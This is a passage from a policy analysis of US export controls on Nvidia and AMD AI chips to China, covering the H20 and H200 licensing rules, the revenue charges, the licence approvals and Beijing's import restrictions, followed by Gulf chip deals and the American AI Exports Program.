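Officials defended the July reversal on market-share grounds. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued for keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was more concerned about Huawei, the obvious supplier for customers Nvidia could not serve. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, stressed the importance of the Chinese market.

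The dependence comes from software. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and the many tools other people have built on it. To move to Huawei, they would have to rewrite and retest much of that work. Developers who stay also add tools that make CUDA more useful to others, and those who leave would do the same for Huawei's system. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in August 2025 that the company wanted "to win the support of every developer" and that American AI technology could become the world's standard (Capital Brief, 2025).

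China's open models gave this argument more weight. Anyone can download a model such as DeepSeek's or Alibaba's Qwen, and a model runs best on the hardware its developers designed it for. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), its report for the quarter that ended in July, warned that the company would lose influence if the most popular open models came to run on competitors' systems. A Chinese laboratory that moved to Huawei chips could therefore win Huawei customers outside China too.

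Nvidia had much to gain from this argument and little evidence for it. In the risk factors of its *2026 Annual Report*, Nvidia later wrote that its exclusion from China had helped competitors build larger groups of developers and customers and challenge it worldwide, but it gave no figures there for how many developers had switched. The argument is still reasonable for the H20 in particular, because Chinese companies' orders in early 2025 show that they found the chip useful enough to keep buying it.

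### Why critics worried about inference

The critics objected to the H20 because it was well suited to inference, which was also why Chinese companies wanted it. Controls based on total processing performance (TPP) rest on the assumption that training is the dangerous use of a chip, so they restrict inference less. The critics argued that this distinction was out of date because inference had become central to progress in AI.

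Reasoning models are one reason. They write out long chains of working before they answer and often do better when they can write more, so developers can get better answers by using more inference. Inference has also become part of training. To improve a reasoning model, developers have it attempt the same problems many times and reward the attempts that succeed. Generating those attempts takes much of the computing and suits the H20. AI agents add to demand because an agent working on a task for hours generates far more text than a chatbot answering a question.

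Nvidia's own announcements supported the critics' argument. When the company reported the H20 charge in May 2025, Huang said in the same statement that AI systems were generating ten times as many tokens as a year earlier, and that agents would make demand for computing grow faster.

The critics' case is strongest if automated AI researchers bring about transformative AI within a few years, as the AI Futures Project expects. How many of these researchers a country can run at once will depend on its inference computing, so large numbers of H20s would help China significantly.

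Huawei's limited production weakens the officials' case in the short run. At the output the head of BIS had estimated for 2025, Huawei could not have quickly replaced billions of dollars' worth of H20s, so blocking the chip would have left Chinese companies short of computing power for some time. Sacks's worry about Huawei makes more sense over a longer period, when guaranteed customers could help it expand.

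### Beijing discourages the buyers

The administration granted the first licences in August 2025, but Nvidia also needed customers. Nvidia told investors that month that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the current quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, according to Fortune (2025). It left the H20 out of its official forecast.

One of those issues was security. Members of Congress had proposed requiring certain features in exported chips, and the US government had discussed ways to track chips or slow them down. China's government then publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia replied that the chip had none, but wrote in its quarterly report that the questions had discouraged customers. The proposal was meant to make export controls easier to enforce, but it gave Beijing a reason to tell companies to avoid American chips.

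On 15 September 2025 China's antitrust authorities published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions on which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. They found that Nvidia had done so by offering Chinese customers products degraded to comply with American export controls. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that the Chinese government had encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors and discouraged them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data-centre products, including any designed to comply with the American rules.

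A Chinese government agency endorsed new data-centre standards that could make such chips harder to sell. They concern an accelerator's computing performance relative to its electricity use and its memory bandwidth. The H20 does badly on both measures because Nvidia cut its computing performance but kept its memory fast. It performs about 74 8-bit operations for each byte it can read from memory, compared with about 590 for the H100. Depending on where Chinese officials set the thresholds, the reduced computing performance that satisfied the US government could make the chip fail the Chinese standards.

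Nvidia's results show how little it sold:

| Period | H20 sales |
|---|---|
| Late January to April 2025 | $4.6 billion before the licence requirement; another $2.5 billion not shipped |
| Late April to July 2025 | None to customers in China; about $650 million to a customer elsewhere |
| From August 2025, under licence | About $60 million |

The sale outside China let Nvidia recover $180 million of its earlier charge. In November Kress said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" and blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sold essentially no data-centre chips to China that quarter. Nvidia wrote in its *2026 Annual Report* that it was still effectively shut out of China's data-centre computing market at the end of its financial year in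 late January 2026.

Nvidia's figures don't show which of Kress's two explanations is right. Companies that stayed away because Beijing told them to might return when it relented, but if they stayed away because Chinese chips had become good enough, they already depended much less on American ones. The figures do show that Lutnick's plan required Beijing's consent. Beijing had good reason to refuse, since a country that depends on American chips can lose them at short notice, as China had in April. Nvidia similarly said in its annual report that the mere possibility of further controls had reduced demand and helped suppliers whose products Washington was less likely to restrict.

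### Charging for an export licence

The 15% share applied to both Nvidia and AMD, and it suited neither technology denial nor the pursuit of market share. If the H20 gave China a dangerous amount of computing power, paying the US government would not reduce the danger. If selling the chip was in the American interest, the payment made that harder by adding to the cost of each sale. A company that gives up 15% of its revenue has to raise its price by almost 18% to earn as much per chip as before, and Huawei did not have to make this payment.

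The share would be easier to defend as a charge for the risk each sale creates if it varied with the chip and the customer. A flat percentage also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it should judge on security grounds. That concern extended beyond chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

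The arrangement also faced two legal objections. The US Constitution bars taxes on exports, and the export control statute bars fees for licences. The 15% share looks like an export tax because the government receives a percentage of the revenue from exported goods. If the government argued that the payment was a condition of the licence rather than a tax, it would come closer to admitting that it was charging a licence fee.

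The companies had little freedom to decline the payment because the government could refuse the licences. This weakens a defence that could be made of the arrangement, that the companies had agreed to pay and the law does not forbid a voluntary payment. Nvidia warned in its quarterly report that any request for a share of revenue could expose it to litigation, raise its costs and benefit competitors that did not have to pay.

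In its annual report, Nvidia described the demand only as an "expectation" on the part of officials and wrote that the government had published no regulation to put it into law. In August 2025, Kress said that Nvidia had its licences and would not have to pay until she saw "a true regulatory document", according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales*.

Nvidia's account of the licences records no payment to the government. A full 15% share of the $60 million in sales would have been only $9 million. The same share of the $2 billion to $5 billion in sales that Nvidia had thought possible in one quarter would have been $300 million to $750 million.

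Officials still wanted a share of the revenue. In its annual report, Nvidia described the expectation as "15% or more" of revenue from licensed sales of its products, no longer only the H20. For the H200, the government used a 25% tariff, which applies when the chips enter the United States for inspection on their way to China. This made the charge an import duty, which the Constitution's ban on export taxes covers less clearly.

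## The H200 chip: licensed sales with a 25% charge

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings. The offer also covered the MI325X, a comparable chip from AMD. Eight months earlier his administration had stopped sales of the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's computing power.

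BIS turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026, and by May it had approved exports of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. Most of them apparently never reached a data centre in mainland China, because the Chinese government restricted imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them.

### What the H200 can do

The H200 uses the same processor as Nvidia's H100 and has the same total processing performance (TPP), about 15,800. It differs in its memory, which holds 141 GB instead of 80 GB and transfers 4.8 TB a second instead of 3.35 TB.

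Unlike the H20, the H200 is good at training as well as inference. With a model that fills 70 GB, its memory bandwidth allows about 69 tokens a second for a single user (4,800 GB/s ÷ 70 GB), compared with 57 for the H20. It also keeps its advantage in a busy data centre, because it reaches the limit of its computing speed at around 200 simultaneous requests, while the H20 reaches its limit at 40.

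Nvidia has since brought out two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin. It also asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips in China, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### The conditions for a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below ceilings on both total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth. The 2023 thresholds had ignored memory bandwidth, the feature that made the H20 so useful.

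| | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,400 | 4.0 TB per second |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 TB per second |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6.0 TB per second |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review | below 21,000 | below 6.5 TB per second |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8.0 TB per second |

A chip also had to be already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia could not design a new chip for China that fell just below the ceilings, as it had with the H20.

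The rule also limits quantity. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount that American customers have received for use in the United States since the chip went on sale. If those customers have received a million H200s, Nvidia may export up to 500,000. The cap applies to each product separately, so AMD's exports do not use up Nvidia's allowance. The cap also stops growing once American customers move to newer chips, because only sales of the same product count.

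To protect American buyers, the exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order for advanced chips or divert factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. The capacity condition is hard to meet if read strictly, because TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H200's generation) and Blackwell chips on closely related production processes. As long as American demand for Blackwell exceeds supply, almost any new batch of H200s takes up capacity that could have made Blackwell chips for American customers.

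The conditions on Chinese buyers mostly concern who may use the chips. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, describe the physical security of the site, and explain how the buyer screens its customers. It must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. A buyer that rents out computing power may not share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees.

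That last condition fits badly with how Chinese companies work. Alibaba rents out computing power and also publishes the weights of its Qwen models. Read literally, the rule would stop it from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s. If Alibaba obeyed, the United States would lose one of the benefits that supporters of the sales had hoped for, popular open models developed on American hardware. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because BIS would have few ways to prove which chips had trained a model.

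Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must test a sample to check that the chips are no more powerful than the application claims. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale. The test is a good safeguard against exporters shipping more powerful chips than the licence allows, but it gives no information about what happens to the chips in China.

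Alibaba could apply under the new policy for H200s to use in Hangzhou, but BIS still presumes denial if the company wants the same chips for a data centre in Singapore. The rule therefore favours the site where American officials have less influence, since an American inspector could more easily visit the one in Singapore and Washington could more easily have it shut down.

### How a tariff became the 25% charge

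The government collects its 25% as an import duty, which avoids some of the legal objections to the payment it had wanted for the H20. The chips have to enter the United States for the duty to apply. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, and Nvidia would ordinarily have no reason to ship them to China through the United States.

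The licensing rule offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and exports from anywhere else remain under a presumption of denial, as the law firm Covington (2026) points out. An H200 bound for China therefore travels from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the duty and a laboratory tests the chip, and then goes on to China.

Trump imposed the duty on 14 January in a proclamation, Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It applies to chips in either of two narrow ranges:

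- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB per second
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB per second

The H200 falls in the first range and the MI325X in the second. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but is not subject to the duty because its memory is slower. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, industry and government, among other uses. The duty therefore falls on chips not intended for use in the United States, according to *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case.

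American customs law often lets importers reclaim the duty on goods they later export, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. Importers also commonly avoid duty by keeping goods in a foreign trade zone, which counts as outside the customs territory. The licensing rule appears to block that route too, because it requires the laboratory to test the chips inside the customs territory.

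Trump's proclamation imposed the duty under a law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. His stated reason, America's dependence on foreign chips, has little to do with China. But the duty exempts most of the imported chips that Americans use and falls on chips that soon leave the country. It makes more sense as a way to collect the fee he had announced in December.

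If Nvidia declared its chips at the price its Chinese customers paid, the duty on the $2.4 billion of sales would be $600 million. The declared value could be lower, and the government would then receive less than 25% of the revenue.

### Who received licences

BIS approved only small quantities at first, but by May it had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. Licence applications are normally confidential, but on 19 November Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control statute to publish them. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), Nvidia and AMD had together asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

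A partial breakdown appears in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026):

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

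The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that BIS applied a limit to each buyer, but ByteDance and Tencent each obtained twice that number by ordering from both manufacturers. AMD's licences for the two companies were in the names of subsidiaries. The Diffusion Rule had counted small orders against the ultimate parent company to prevent this kind of doubling.

Eastland and Ford also report, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, that Alibaba requested about 950,000 chips and received approval for less than a tenth of them, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got all they requested. The records do not identify the chip models. If all the applications were for chips covered by the January rule, the 50% cap alone would have ruled out many of them, because exporting 3.4 million chips would require American customers to have received 6.8 million of the same products.

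Mast objected that some of the buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to the Chinese military. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, well before BIS licensed large sales to it. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were added in June 2026, after BIS had approved their purchases. The list does not itself forbid exports, and the January rule excludes military users under a separate definition.

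The committee also claimed that Nvidia had asked to supply its Chinese customers through companies that may be smuggling fronts. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Nvidia replied to the committee's disclosures that the licensing process had taken more than half a year and that the licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Both accounts could be true, since an official is most likely to press for speed when a review has been slow.

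### What reached China

All the approvals in the records, which date from 11 May, had the status "Approved, not shipped". Two months later, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

The delay was increasingly on the Chinese side. In July, according to The Information, officials in Beijing let DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and other developers know that they could apply to buy a limited number of H200s for training. The officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference where possible. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a November Reuters article carried by AsiaOne, repeated these details. Nvidia told investors in August that the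 Chinese government was restricting the sales, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

One unnamed source told Reuters that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, and others said that small quantities had arrived through intermediaries. But two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland.

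American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips would already have needed a licence. Under those rules they counted as exported, though no mainland company could yet legally use them.

On 17 November, Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. In the previous quarter, sales to China had made up less than 1%. News reports often call the $2.4 billion H200 revenue, but the Indian newspaper Financial Express warns that the figure covers the whole Hopper family and that Nvidia did not give a separate number for the H200.

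| Figure | Date | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 879,000 chips approved | To May 2026 | BIS records, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| "Minimal" H200 exports | 14 July | Jeffrey Kessler, in testimony to Congress |
| Beijing to allow fewer than 200,000 H200s | July | Press report |
| 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 6 November | Press report, from two unnamed people |
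| About 10,000 H200s each for several companies | 6 November | Press report, from one unnamed person |
| $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales | Quarter to 25 October | Nvidia |

The press report of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. If Nvidia had sold all of them for $2.4 billion, each would have cost only $4,000. Prices on China's unofficial market were far higher. According to AsiaOne, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan there by the end of October, or about $110,000 per chip including the rest of the server. Even a year earlier, when the server cost about a third as much, the price was roughly $37,000 per chip.

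Nvidia therefore cannot have recorded the sale of most of the Hong Kong stock by 25 October. It may still have owned the chips, or the estimate may be too high. The licences are another reason to doubt the estimate. At least 300,000 of the chips approved by May were apparently AMD's, which leaves at most about 580,000 for Nvidia, so a stock of 600,000 H200s would have required nearly all of Nvidia's approvals and some new ones. The figure of about 10,000 chips per company fits the revenue better. At $25,000 to $37,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 65,000 to 96,000 chips, enough for six to nine buyers at that figure.

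### Nvidia stops shipping

On the same call, Kress told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Beijing's restrictions are one possible reason for the halt, since Nvidia had little reason to send more chips while hundreds of thousands were stuck in Hong Kong. The timing also suggests a political reason. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November after reports of affairs, including one with a Chinese business executive who American officials say had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Four days later the administration announced its rule on offshore computing. The next day Nvidia disclosed the halt and a new board committee on national security and export controls. The company's chair, Harvey Jones, said that its next chief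 executive would have to "navigate those waters very carefully".

The board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. On 1 December, the leaders of two House committees questioned him under oath behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that he said Nvidia complies with export law and that he did not believe the relationship had compromised national security.

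Huang also acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said after the session that Huang had not specifically said he believed Nvidia's chips were among them. But in a written statement quoted by Ng in *Five takeaways from Jensen Huang's 11-hour questioning in Washington*, Meeks said Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had been diverted. The committees plan to publish a transcript, which should resolve the discrepancy.

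### How much computing power the chips would add

The simplest way to estimate the effect of the sales is to multiply the number of chips by their TPP. For the stock reported in Hong Kong:

600,000 × 15,832 ≈ 9.5 billion TPP

9,500,000,000 ÷ 790,000,000 ≈ 12

The stock is therefore about twelve times the default three-year cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for countries such as India and Poland. The other quantities vary widely by the same measure, depending on whether one counts what the companies requested, what Washington approved or what Beijing would accept.

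| Quantity | Number of chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the default country cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by Nvidia and AMD | 3.4 million | 54 billion | 68 |
| Approved by BIS to May | 879,000 | 13.9 billion | 18 |
| Reported in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 9.5 billion | 12 |
| Beijing's reported limit | under 200,000 | under 3.2 billion | under 4 |
| Nvidia's sales, late July to October (estimate) | 65,000–96,000 | 1.0–1.5 billion | 1.3–1.9 |

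These estimates treat every chip as an H200. They somewhat understate the computing power in the first two rows, because an MI325X has about a third more TPP. The estimate in the last row may be too high if part of the $2.4 billion came from servers or networking equipment, or too low if Nvidia sold many cheaper Hopper chips.

Chinese production is a better comparison than the American caps. At Kessler's production estimate for 2025, Huawei's AI chips totalled less than 3.2 billion TPP. The chips that BIS approved by May had more than four times that much computing power, and those in Hong Kong three times. Even the smaller number that Beijing was reportedly willing to accept could have roughly matched a year of Huawei's output. Huawei may have made many more chips in 2026, which would reduce these ratios. China also has other chipmakers and a stock of older American chips, so the proportional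 increase in its total computing power would be smaller than the comparison with Huawei suggests.

What a developer could do with the chips depends on how many it can bring together. At 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, a cluster of H200s would need the following times for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model's weights:

| Cluster | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
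|---|---|
| 10,000 H200s (reported deliveries to one company) | about 10 months |
| 75,000 H200s (one company's full licence from Nvidia) | about 6 weeks |
| 600,000 H200s (the whole reported stock) | about 5 days |

No company could have assembled the whole stock, because BIS had divided its approvals among many buyers. A company could train several models of this size in a year with 75,000 chips, or a single model with 10,000. The base model behind DeepSeek's R1 took about a thirtieth as many operations to train, so 10,000 H200s could repeat that run in about ten days. Developers need many runs of that size to test ideas before they commit to a large one.

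### Whether an older chip is safer to sell

The administration mainly defended the policy by arguing that the chips are generations behind the latest American technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump as saying that the sales would also support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

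The H200's age protects part of the American lead. Under the 50% cap, American customers would have at least twice as many H200s as Chinese customers, as well as all the Blackwell and Rubin chips that China could not legally buy. Chinese companies would also pay more for the same results. A B200 has 2.3 times the TPP of an H200, so a Chinese company would need 23 H200s to match the TPP of ten B200s. Since an H200 uses up to 700 watts and a B200 about 1,000, the 23 H200s would also use around 60% more electricity.

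But a buyer that can get enough older chips can make up for most of this. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal about 260,000 B200s by TPP. Using more chips works especially well for inference, because each copy of a model runs on a small group of chips and does not need to exchange data with other copies. Twice as many chips can run about twice as many copies. Training is harder to spread over more, weaker chips because they must constantly share results, but the H200 has the same fast links as the H100, which American companies used to train leading models.

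The comparison with Nvidia's newest products also leaves out what a Chinese company would use if it could not buy the H200. Reuters reported in November that Chinese alternatives had yet to match it, particularly in combination with Nvidia's software. Whether the United States keeps its lead depends on the gap between the H200 and Rubin, but each sale helps China to the extent that the H200 is better than Huawei's chips, and by that standard it is not an old chip. An official following a denial strategy would have to consider both comparisons, and a sale of several hundred thousand H200s looks safe only when the chip is compared with Rubin.

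Supporters of the market-share strategy might accept that drawback if the sales kept Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In written remarks to Congress on 1 December, Huang accepted that national security requires some limits, but argued that banning all chip sales would push China to expand its own industry. Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in this view, but there is good evidence that Chinese companies want its products. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker but comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The high prices for H200 servers on the unofficial market are further evidence.

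However, Beijing's restrictions greatly weakened the argument. Chinese officials reportedly allowed H200s for training but steered inference to domestic processors. They sought American chips where Chinese ones were weakest, and kept the large, growing inference market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Developers would still have used Nvidia's software for training, which is some benefit to the United States. But the sales would take few customers from Huawei if Beijing only allowed imports of chips that Chinese manufacturers could not yet replace.

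The January rule caps H200 exports but does not require China to let its companies use the chips for inference. Beijing can choose any amount below the cap, so China could import enough chips to relieve its training shortage without accepting the dependence that was supposed to justify the sales. Washington could have tried to bargain, for example by licensing large numbers of H200s only if China allowed their use for inference.

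## Exporting the American AI stack to third countries

Beijing limited what American companies could sell in China, so the market-share strategy has better prospects in countries whose governments are eager to buy. Since May 2025 the Trump administration has agreed to let Gulf states import large numbers of advanced chips. It has also set up the American AI Exports Program to promote complete AI systems around the world. By early December 2026 the administration had promised Qatar alone up to 300,000 chips and had picked 33 packages for the program, though no foreign buyer had publicly signed for one.

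Officials use the term *AI stack* for a complete system of chips and servers, data systems, models, security and applications, sold together. Since autumn 2026, US agencies have used "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI", so the programme is now called the American SI Exports Program. In their documents, the new term does not mean AI that exceeds human ability.

### Chips for the Gulf

Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would have a capacity of 5 gigawatts, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. G42, the Emirates' national AI company, leads the consortium that is building it with American partners.

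At roughly 2 kilowatts a chip, including its share of servers and cooling, the 5-gigawatt campus could power about 2.5 million chips. Press reports in May 2025 put the Emirates' import allowance at up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for data centres that American companies would run there. Five years of imports at the maximum rate would fill the campus. In Saudi Arabia the main buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, which announced a first order of 18,000 Nvidia chips in May 2025.

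The licences that followed were much smaller. Washington authorised each of the two countries to buy up to 35,000 chips in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). For the Emirates, that is about a third of what G42 alone was reportedly due in one year. American companies needed separate licences for their data centres in the region, and Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had received some for the Emirates.

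The largest commitment came on 23 November 2026, when US officials agreed, in a partnership deal with Qatar, to authorise up to 300,000 chips through 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

| Country | Number of chips | Recipients | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | up to 500,000 a year | a fifth to G42, the rest to American companies | reported in May 2025 |
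| UAE | up to 35,000 | G42 | authorised in 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | up to 35,000 | Humain | authorised in 2025 |
| Qatar | up to 300,000 through 2028 | 100,000 to QAI, the state AI company; 200,000 to American companies | agreed in November 2026 |
| Israel | more than 200,000 by 2030 | Nvidia's partners | company plan, November 2026 |

The Diffusion Rule's 2027 allowance for a vetted national company would have covered QAI's 100,000 chips if they were all B200s, but not the same number of more powerful chips. The administration rescinded that rule, but in the Gulf it still set limits and conditions, which it negotiated country by country.

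The conditions are meant to prevent diversion to China and remote access by Chinese companies. Commerce requires controls on physical and remote access in Qatar and "know your customer" checks, in which an operator verifies who is renting its computing power. Commerce says these terms are similar to those of its earlier deals in the region. BIS will monitor compliance, but Commerce did not say how often BIS would inspect the sites or what would happen after a breach, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the terms are in practice.

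Having an American company run a data centre in Doha is itself a safeguard, because the company answers to American courts and regulators and controls the accounts through which customers use the chips. Two-thirds of Qatar's chips would go to such companies. Safeguarding QAI's third depends more on Qatar's cooperation, which BIS can encourage mainly by threatening to withhold later shipments.

### What is running in the Emirates

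The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it. The builders planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026, enough to power about 100,000 chips by the estimate above. G42's 35,000 licensed chips would use only about a third of that power.

Greg Jasmin, chief commercial officer of Khazna, which is building the site, gave the most detailed account of progress in August. He said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the announcement and were installing equipment inside. He expected to hand capacity over to customers before the end of the year. But Khazna wants to reassure customers, and The National's *UAE's AI power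 advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported in late October that it was unclear how far the first phase had got. The later phases were still only planned.

The war with Iran has made the rest of the plan harder. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the Emirates in March 2026, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that the Emirates had since begun replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, including underground facilities and air defences. Each site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, which raises costs. A dispersed network also suits inference better than large training runs.

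Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company, already runs Nvidia systems in the UAE for government and other national users. In August it announced that it would add 28 racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, or about 2,000 chips if each rack holds 72, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026). In the same expansion, Aleria is installing 8,640 chips in the United States, with plans for 16,000, so it is putting most of its new computing power there rather than in the UAE.

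### How the exports programme works

The Gulf deals are negotiations with a few rich governments, but the American AI Exports Program is meant to reach many more countries, including those that could not afford a gigawatt data centre. Trump ordered the program in July 2025, in Executive Order 14320, to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", as quoted by CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.

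The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the programme. Commerce launched it in October 2025, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, but did not invite proposals until April 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes the rollout as delayed and "sometimes marred by confusion". One source of confusion was the type of proposal the department wanted.

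The American AI Exports Program has two types of consortium. A pre-set consortium is a standing team of companies that can supply a complete stack to many buyers, while an on-demand consortium forms around one deal and supplies only the layers that deal needs. In March, the U.S. Department of Commerce said in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that the coming call for proposals would include both. The formal call, *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), issued by the International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes exports, covered only pre-set consortia. On-demand applications did not open until 30 November.

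Companies could apply from 1 April to 30 June 2026. A pre-set consortium had to cover five layers:

1. AI hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. Data pipelines and labelling systems
3. AI models and systems
4. Security for the models and systems
5. Applications for particular uses, such as health care, farming or government administration

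An American company must lead each consortium as its "anchor member". Foreign companies may join, but they can supply the largest part of the hardware or the AI model only in exceptional cases, and only in a package for their home country. For example, a French developer could supply the model in a package for France but not in one for Kenya. This exception gives the programme some way to work with governments that want their own companies to benefit.

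Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of its hardware's value comes from US manufacturing, including American parts, assembly and related services. That could be hard to reach for a data centre full of chips made in Taiwan. Because this is only a presumption, a package that falls short can still be selected, and one that meets the figure can still fail on other grounds.

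The rules against Chinese participation are firmer. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in a "country of concern" or have a majority owner from one. The term currently means China, including Hong Kong and Macau, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Commerce also rejects packages that contain Chinese open-weight models, even if an American company would run them. It is more lenient with hardware, probably because few data centres could avoid every Chinese component. Applicants have to disclose hardware from Chinese suppliers.

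Selected consortia can get three kinds of help:

- **Licences:** BIS gives their export applications priority.
- **Finance:** officials refer them to federal lenders and insurers, which still make their own decisions.
- **Diplomacy:** American officials introduce them to foreign governments and may argue for their bids.

Even after selecting a consortium, Commerce reserves the right to refuse it a licence, decline to advocate for it, or support a rival American bid. The diplomatic network is still an asset for smaller companies. The programme will draw on ambassadors and commercial officers around the world, according to *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts.

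### The first 33 packages

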